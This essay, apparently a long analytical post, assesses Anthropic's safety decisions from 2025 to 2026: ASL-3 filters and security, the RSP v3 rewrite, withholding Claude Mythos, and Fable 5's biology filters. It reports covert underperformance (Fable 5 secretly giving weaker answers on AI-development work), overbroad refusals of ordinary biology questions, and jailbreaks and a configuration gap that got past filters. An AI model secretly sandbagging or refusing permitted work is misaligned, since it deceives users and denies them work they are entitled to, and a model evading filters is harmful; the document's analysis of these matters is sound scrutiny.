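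An average also doesn't show who gets refused. Mowshowitz expected false alarms to be very rare except in certain areas of advanced biology, and perhaps in chemistry or nuclear physics. If, for example, biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.073% would mean that Claude refused about one in 14 of their requests. A filter that most customers never notice could therefore drive a few of them away. When Mowshowitz asked for real examples of false alarms, one person reported setting off the filter while joking about a drugs laboratory, and another while reading scientific documents. He pointed out that annoyed users could switch to Sonnet 4, or leave Anthropic for OpenAI's or Google's models.

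### What the security cost

Anthropic has not said how much it spent on protecting the model weights. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5% to 10% that the ASL-3 standard anticipated. It would have needed many of these people anyway to protect customers' data and its own trade secrets.

The same is true of many of the more than 100 new controls. Anthropic acknowledged that most of the measures it described were established good practice at other security-conscious companies. In July 2023 it had already discussed one of the stricter ones, the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. A stolen model would also be a commercial disaster, so even a company unconcerned about bioweapons would have wanted much of this protection.

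The controls slowed work for some employees, who had to justify their access to the weights and get extra reviews for some code changes. Anthropic used Claude to help with routine reviews and wrote that the stricter process did not significantly slow its engineers. To limit how fast data can leave secure systems, staff first had to find out where data was flowing, which also made attacks easier to detect.

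Anthropic had not completely finished the security programme by the launch, and still planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It had also narrowed the security requirement eight days before the launch. ASL-3 security may have been manageable partly because Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet.

### The cost of getting ready

By 22 May, Anthropic had paid for most of the preparation. Releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have saved the cost of running the filters and dealing with blocked customers, but not recovered the money and time spent building the filters. The case that activation was an easy call is strongest if we count only the costs Anthropic could still avoid that day.

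Anthropic had spent many months preparing the ASL-3 safeguards. It published a plan for them in October 2024, and in its February 2025 summary it said it hoped the filters would allow it to release models that had passed the CBRN threshold. It was already running simpler filters with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to monitor prompts and answers for breaches of its rules. It then paid outsiders to attack the new ASL-3 filters before Opus 4 came out.

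Most of this cost was staff time. Anthropic paid only $55,000 in prizes to the winners of its public jailbreaking contest, but the paper on the second generation of filters lists 29 authors, including Kaplan and Leike, two of the company's most senior scientists. Karnofsky's account shows that the work also took time from staff in many departments who had other priorities. While researchers were building filters, they were not improving Claude's coding, the main area in which Anthropic was competing for customers.

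Anthropic's caution also seems to have delayed an earlier model. In February 2025, five members of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities received the results of a controlled trial. The results suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five studied the data for hours but could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held up the release for ten days. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, gives this account based on a TIME investigation published in March 2026.

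Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), published three days before Opus 4 came out, reported that senior safety staff had messaged Amodei about the bioweapons danger in mid-February, when a model was days from release and competitors were rushing out their own. Part of the story was therefore public before the activation, so Anthropic did not invent the scare later to make the activation look better, although the details probably came from its own employees.

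Ten days is a modest delay, much shorter than the six weeks reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's total sales over ten days were about $36 million at the time, and it kept selling its older models during the delay, so it probably lost only a small part of that. The risk of falling behind a competitor is harder to estimate. Still, the delay shows that Anthropic was willing to hold back a model for a short time over a biological risk it could not resolve, a larger sacrifice than any it visibly made for Opus 4.

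The episode can also support the easy-call reading. In February, when the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic took ten more days and then released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. In May, when they were ready, it decided that it could not rule out the danger from Opus 4. A company that admits doubt only when its safeguards are ready would act this way. The test results could also explain the change, because Opus 4 helped novices much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the planning trial. These explanations could both be partly right, and we can't tell from the two decisions alone how much each contributed.

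### Readiness was the aim of the policy

Defenders of Anthropic can reply that the safeguards were ready because the policy had worked. A company that promises to hold models back until its safeguards are ready, and plans well, will finish the safeguards before it needs them and so seem to give up nothing at launch. It would be odd to give Anthropic more credit if its safeguards had not been ready.

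The small model from earlier, with its invented numbers, shows what this reply gets right. In that model, looking careful was worth 10 to any company. Suppose that preparing the safeguards costs 9 and running them costs 3. By launch day the 9 has already been spent, so even an insincere company would switch the safeguards on for the remaining 3. But an insincere company would not have started the work, because the full cost was then 12. An observer who looked only at launch day would miss the 9 already spent, which is most of the signal's cost.

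The reply is weaker if a company can reuse the same safeguards. According to Amodei, Anthropic had released four models under ASL-3 by January 2026: Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the preparation cost of 9 is spread over four releases, it comes to 2.25 each, and the total cost per release falls to 5.25. An insincere company that gained 10 from each release would willingly pay that. In early 2025 Anthropic could reasonably expect its later models to need the filters too, so even the cost of preparation is limited evidence of sincerity.

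The safeguards' readiness is still evidence that the policy influenced the company, because the policy pushed people to do the work before a launch depended on it. Whether they did it out of concern or for commercial advantage is a separate question.

### Were the safeguards cheap because they were weak?

Anthropic kept the cost of the filters down partly by making them small and narrow, since a filter that blocks less usually costs less. The low cost would not be an achievement if the filters failed to stop attackers.

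The filters made a large difference in Anthropic's own tests. Of 10,000 artificially generated attacks, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% against one with the filters from the first paper. In the public contest that February, the filters held for five days before four people beat them, and Anthropic judged that only one of the four had found a true universal jailbreak.

The FAR.AI testers who got past Opus 4's filters within days of its release later conceded that their test concerned chemical weapons, and that they had missed a footnote in which Anthropic limited the filters to biology. Their first result therefore showed how narrow the safeguards were rather than how easily they broke. The skilled team then found a weakness in the biological filters as well, after about 40 hours of work. They reported it and Anthropic patched it, so the process for finding and repairing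 weaknesses worked.

Cunningham and colleagues found something similar when they tested the previous generation. In about 695,000 attempts, paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these let them get answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers said these took an average of 27 hours to find, which is not long for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

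A real attacker may find it harder, for two reasons. Only about one in 174,000 attempts succeeded (four out of 695,000), and someone sending that many suspicious requests to Claude would risk a ban. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. When the researchers tried two of them on Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice might not notice the wrong answers. But because the damage varied so much, the researchers warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that did less damage.

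The second generation of filters took less compute to run and did better in tests. Over more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. But the counts of weaknesses are small enough that, if the old and new filters were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new ones would occur about 15% of the time. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

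So low overhead does not prove that the filters were weak. Good engineering seems to have reduced their overhead and probably made them stronger too. But Anthropic had not yet done most of that engineering in May 2025, and experts could overcome the filters that protected Opus 4. Mowshowitz thought this was consistent with ASL-3, which was meant to make jailbreaks harder to achieve and easier to detect, and could not stop a sufficiently determined attacker.

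Anthropic hires people through outside companies to talk to its models and judge the answers. In the most serious known failure, the biological filters did not run on these conversations for eleven months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web, writes that Anthropic disclosed the failure that August. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with its models without the filters. A setting meant for internal use, rather than a jailbreak, had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Many of the outside companies did not screen their workers well enough to keep out even attackers with modest skills, and Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them.

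Anthropic later used a newer Claude model to search everything these people had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. This suggests there was little or no misuse, although the search could have missed some.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the disclosure, Mowshowitz (2026) was troubled that the mistake had lasted so long and affected so many people. He agreed with Anthropic that the main worry was what it implied about other, undiscovered gaps. He wrote that if someone claimed to have beaten the filters, there was a good chance they had bypassed the filters rather than defeated them.

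The gap counts against the view that Anthropic acted out of caution, because a cautious company should do unseen work as carefully as visible work. Checking that the filters were on everywhere would have taken very little work compared with building them, and nobody did it for almost a year. But the failure looks like carelessness, because Anthropic gained almost nothing by leaving the filters off. It also published the mistake when, in Mowshowitz's view, it did not have to, and a company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to keep quiet.

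## What did Anthropic do when caution became more expensive?

Anthropic had its safeguards ready in May 2025 and could release Opus 4 immediately. It faced harder choices in 2026. In February it withdrew its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. In April it kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model was so good at hacking. In June it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost every question about biology.

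These choices are weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed in May 2025, because so much had changed since then. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, so a pause would have put far more money at risk. Competitors had stronger models, and the US government had become more interested in winning the AI race than in regulating it. Different people also influenced the RSP. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, had joined full-time only four months before the activation.

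In 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalled that many staff could read early discussions of something like it in January 2025, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. So Karnofsky, whose main job was the RSP, already wanted to replace its hardest promises when Anthropic activated ASL-3. This doesn't mean the company's doubt about Opus 4 was false, but some people inside Anthropic evidently saw the policy as less binding than the public did.

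If each of the three readings described how Anthropic generally behaves, we would expect different things from it in 2026.

| Situation | Caution | Marketing | Easy call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has promised safeguards it may be unable to build in time | It keeps the promise, or gives safety reasons for changing it | It keeps the famous promise on paper and weakens the details | It keeps the safeguards it already has and drops the promise to stop for the others |
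| A new model is very good at hacking, and the safeguards aren't ready | It holds the model back and accepts lost sales | It exaggerates the danger and offers the model to customers worth impressing | It releases the model with whatever safeguards it has |
| Its biology filters can't yet tell harmless questions from dangerous ones | It blocks too much and puts up with complaints | It talks about the danger but avoids annoying customers | It uses narrow filters that few customers notice |

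### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The third version of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic had at least implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins instead with recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But it no longer commits to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model weights, and only recommends it for the industry. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures of this kind if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

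Anthropic also began requiring itself to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally. The roadmap lists non-binding safety goals, and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which says its strictest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that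 the company was making a U-turn.

Karnofsky, an insider, said Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. He said that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little benefit to the public. He therefore felt pressure to conclude that models were still below those thresholds.

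He also argued that a lone pause would fail as a warning. Without strong evidence of danger, he thought, Anthropic would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund partly disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have led others to act. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

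The new policy supports the view that Anthropic kept to ASL-3 partly because the burden was manageable. Anthropic still promised the safeguards it was already running, but no longer promised to halt for those it might be unable to build. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay by a software engineer who had recommended the company to others, makes this argument in its title. It notes that Anthropic kept the promise to pause while its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, and dropped it when the valuation reached $380 billion.

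The essay doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the history of the drafts suggests that the change began earlier. Karnofsky started pushing for the new policy when Anthropic was worth about a sixth of what it was worth when the policy came out. A sincere company would also give up a promise if it decided that keeping it would do more harm than good, which is what Anthropic says happened.

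### Was it a broken promise?

Many people who had followed the policy closely felt Anthropic had broken its word. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the text was clear, and had not said it would never change.

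Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, complained that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. Thomas partly agreed, writing that Anthropic and many of its employees had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they proved to be, and that this had shown poor judgment.

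Anthropic's defenders point to an escape clause in the old policy, which since October 2024 had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz thought the new policy went much further, because Anthropic might now be the first to cross a threshold rather than following a reckless competitor across it.

Some of the harshest critics still thought Anthropic was right to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it, but he wanted people to hold the company responsible for breaking it. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he thought showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. But he thought other companies and governments would now find it harder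 to trust any AI company's promises.

Williams and Freund explain why they came to think the change was the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its view would have put less careful companies in the lead. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but that would have given its staff a reason to play down how much risk they were adding. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the promise and say why. Williams and Freund's first reaction had been rather negative, and they still worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

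This openness doesn't fit the marketing reading well. Anthropic gave up its most famous promise in public, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dialled back its safety commitments. A company concerned mainly with its image could have left the promise alone until a model made the choice unavoidable. Anthropic also says it rejected defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, because that would undermine the spirit of the policy. It had been much less open about the footnote it edited in May 2025.

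The change fits the caution reading less well. Anthropic gave safety reasons for it, but they were reasons to keep going when danger might be near. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic also kept revising the new policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

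### Withholding Claude Mythos

Six weeks after withdrawing the promise to pause, Anthropic held back its best model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Criminals could use the same ability to break into computers, and Anthropic did not yet have filters that could reliably block the most dangerous requests.

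Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The public got a model of this class nine weeks later, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

It is hard to say how much this cost Anthropic. It offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and gave $4 million to groups that maintain free software. Its revenue was then running at about $30 billion a year, so the free use was worth little more than a day's sales. The sales it lost by not offering Mythos to everyone could have been much larger. But Stratechery notes that AI companies had more demand for computing than they could meet. If Anthropic was short of computing, it could serve customers of its other models with the capacity Mythos would have used, which would reduce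 the loss.

Anthropic could also expect some return. Once the free use ran out, it planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, well above the $15 and $75 it had charged for Opus 4. The announcement also brought enormous publicity, along with accusations of hype, which few reporters had made in May 2025.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* but doubted that the model was as dangerous as it sounded. He quoted a friend's view that outsiders can't separate real concern from fear used as marketing, which is why governments need to oversee such releases.

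Marcus was more critical in a second essay, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the test had been much easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off "sandboxing", which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least when researchers simplified the task, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than other recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

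In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport supported the third point with figures. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%. He called this solid incremental progress. The same figures mean that Mythos failed about half as often, which sounds more impressive, so the argument can't be settled from the scores alone.

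The second point also had good replies. In the comparison with downloadable models, researchers gave the models selected pieces of flawed code, which made the flaws much easier to find than in a large program. The researchers also did not report how often the models raised false alarms.

The best reply came from the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Mythos itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

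The British testers agreed with Marcus that real targets are harder. Their simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests showed that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could break into well-defended ones. Later results made the danger look greater. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" the institute's forecast, under which AI's hacking ability was already doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5's result also meant that Anthropic, acting alone, could keep such abilities from the public only briefly.

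Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, but argued that fear is an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy. That charge is more about power than sales. Altman also ran Anthropic's main competitor. Willison (2026), who has no such stake, reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He reported that Anthropic's stated reason was to give the software industry time to prepare.

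Mythos is better evidence of caution than Opus 4 was, because this time Anthropic visibly held back a model whose safeguards weren't ready. Independent testers also published results that supported much of the warning, whereas Anthropic's account of the government tests of Opus 4 gave no results. The publicity makes it hard to rule out a commercial motive, even though the danger was real.

The decision is weaker evidence that written promises make companies careful. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February, and even the old policy had listed them only as an ability under assessment. So Anthropic was using its own judgment when it restricted Mythos. Mowshowitz had written a few days earlier that he had more hope for a company taking a stand now than for one promising to take a stand later.

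Anthropic showed restraint in limiting access to Mythos, but its security was less impressive. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group got into the model on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. Restricting a model to a few dozen organisations protects the public only if those organisations and their suppliers can keep everyone else out.

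### Claude Fable 5 and the price of broad filters

Fable 5 is the closest comparison with Opus 4, because it involved the same kind of danger and safeguard. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company's tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant help unavailable elsewhere. The company was also worried about skilled attackers, including state weapons programmes, who disguise their work as ordinary research.

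The filters were correspondingly broader than the ones on Opus 4. At launch, they caught almost every biology question, including those from people asking about their symptoms or blood test results. The system passed these questions to a less capable model and told the user it had done so.

Anthropic knew that this would frustrate people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". On 7 August, about two months after the release, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the filters' rules, consulted experts and retrained the filters. In its tests, these changes cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. But Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecule design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it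 for much of their work.

This was a real cost to Anthropic, which wants drug companies as customers. In 2025 Kaplan had wanted to spare customers, but the company now accepted that its safeguards would affect a whole field. This decision does not fit the easy-call reading if that reading means that Anthropic adopts only precautions that customers hardly notice.

But the broad filters also saved Anthropic money. Anthropic wrote that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months until it had better filters. Blocking nearly all of biology let it start selling the model immediately to programmers, banks and everyone else. Both options were serious precautions, and Anthropic chose the cheaper one. Outsiders can't tell how much it saved, because it published no figures for the customers or sales it lost. The timing also mattered commercially, because the company had confidentially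 filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

Another restriction in the launch looked much worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model secretly gave weaker answers when it detected work on developing advanced AI. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but users would not know when it happened to them. After a day of protest, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible.

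Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering other people's. A company worried about reckless AI development might sincerely want such a restriction, but it would also benefit from slowing its competitors. The biology filters are better evidence of caution because they inconvenienced Anthropic's own customers and could have driven them away.

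### Calls for everyone to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic said that it could not sensibly stop alone, and for the rest of the year it argued for a coordinated slowdown. On 4 June, three days after confirming that it had filed to sell shares, the company published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that the world should keep the option of slowing down. Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

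*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objected that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one competitor would always refuse. Karnofsky, however, had thought that a company near the front of a race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has already dropped out. Both points can be right, since the offer may be sincere and still require nothing of Anthropic until other companies accept it.

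In September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let governments block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", repeating his accusation from the year before.

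All three readings can explain these proposals. A cautious company that believes it would fall too far behind if it stopped alone would ask for a law that also binds its competitors. Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, and talk of dangerously powerful models still draws attention to them. The support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis makes it less likely that Amodei was trying to handicap his largest rivals, although smaller companies could still find the rules harder to meet.

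The proposed wait would probably hurt Anthropic more than holding back Mythos did. The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, about as long as the proposed wait, but Anthropic could use Mythos during that time. According to Favaro and Clark, Anthropic's own model writes more than 80% of the code the company ships, so a ban on using a new model to build its successor would slow the company's main work. Anthropic could adopt such a wait before any law requires it, which would be much stronger evidence of caution than asking for the law.
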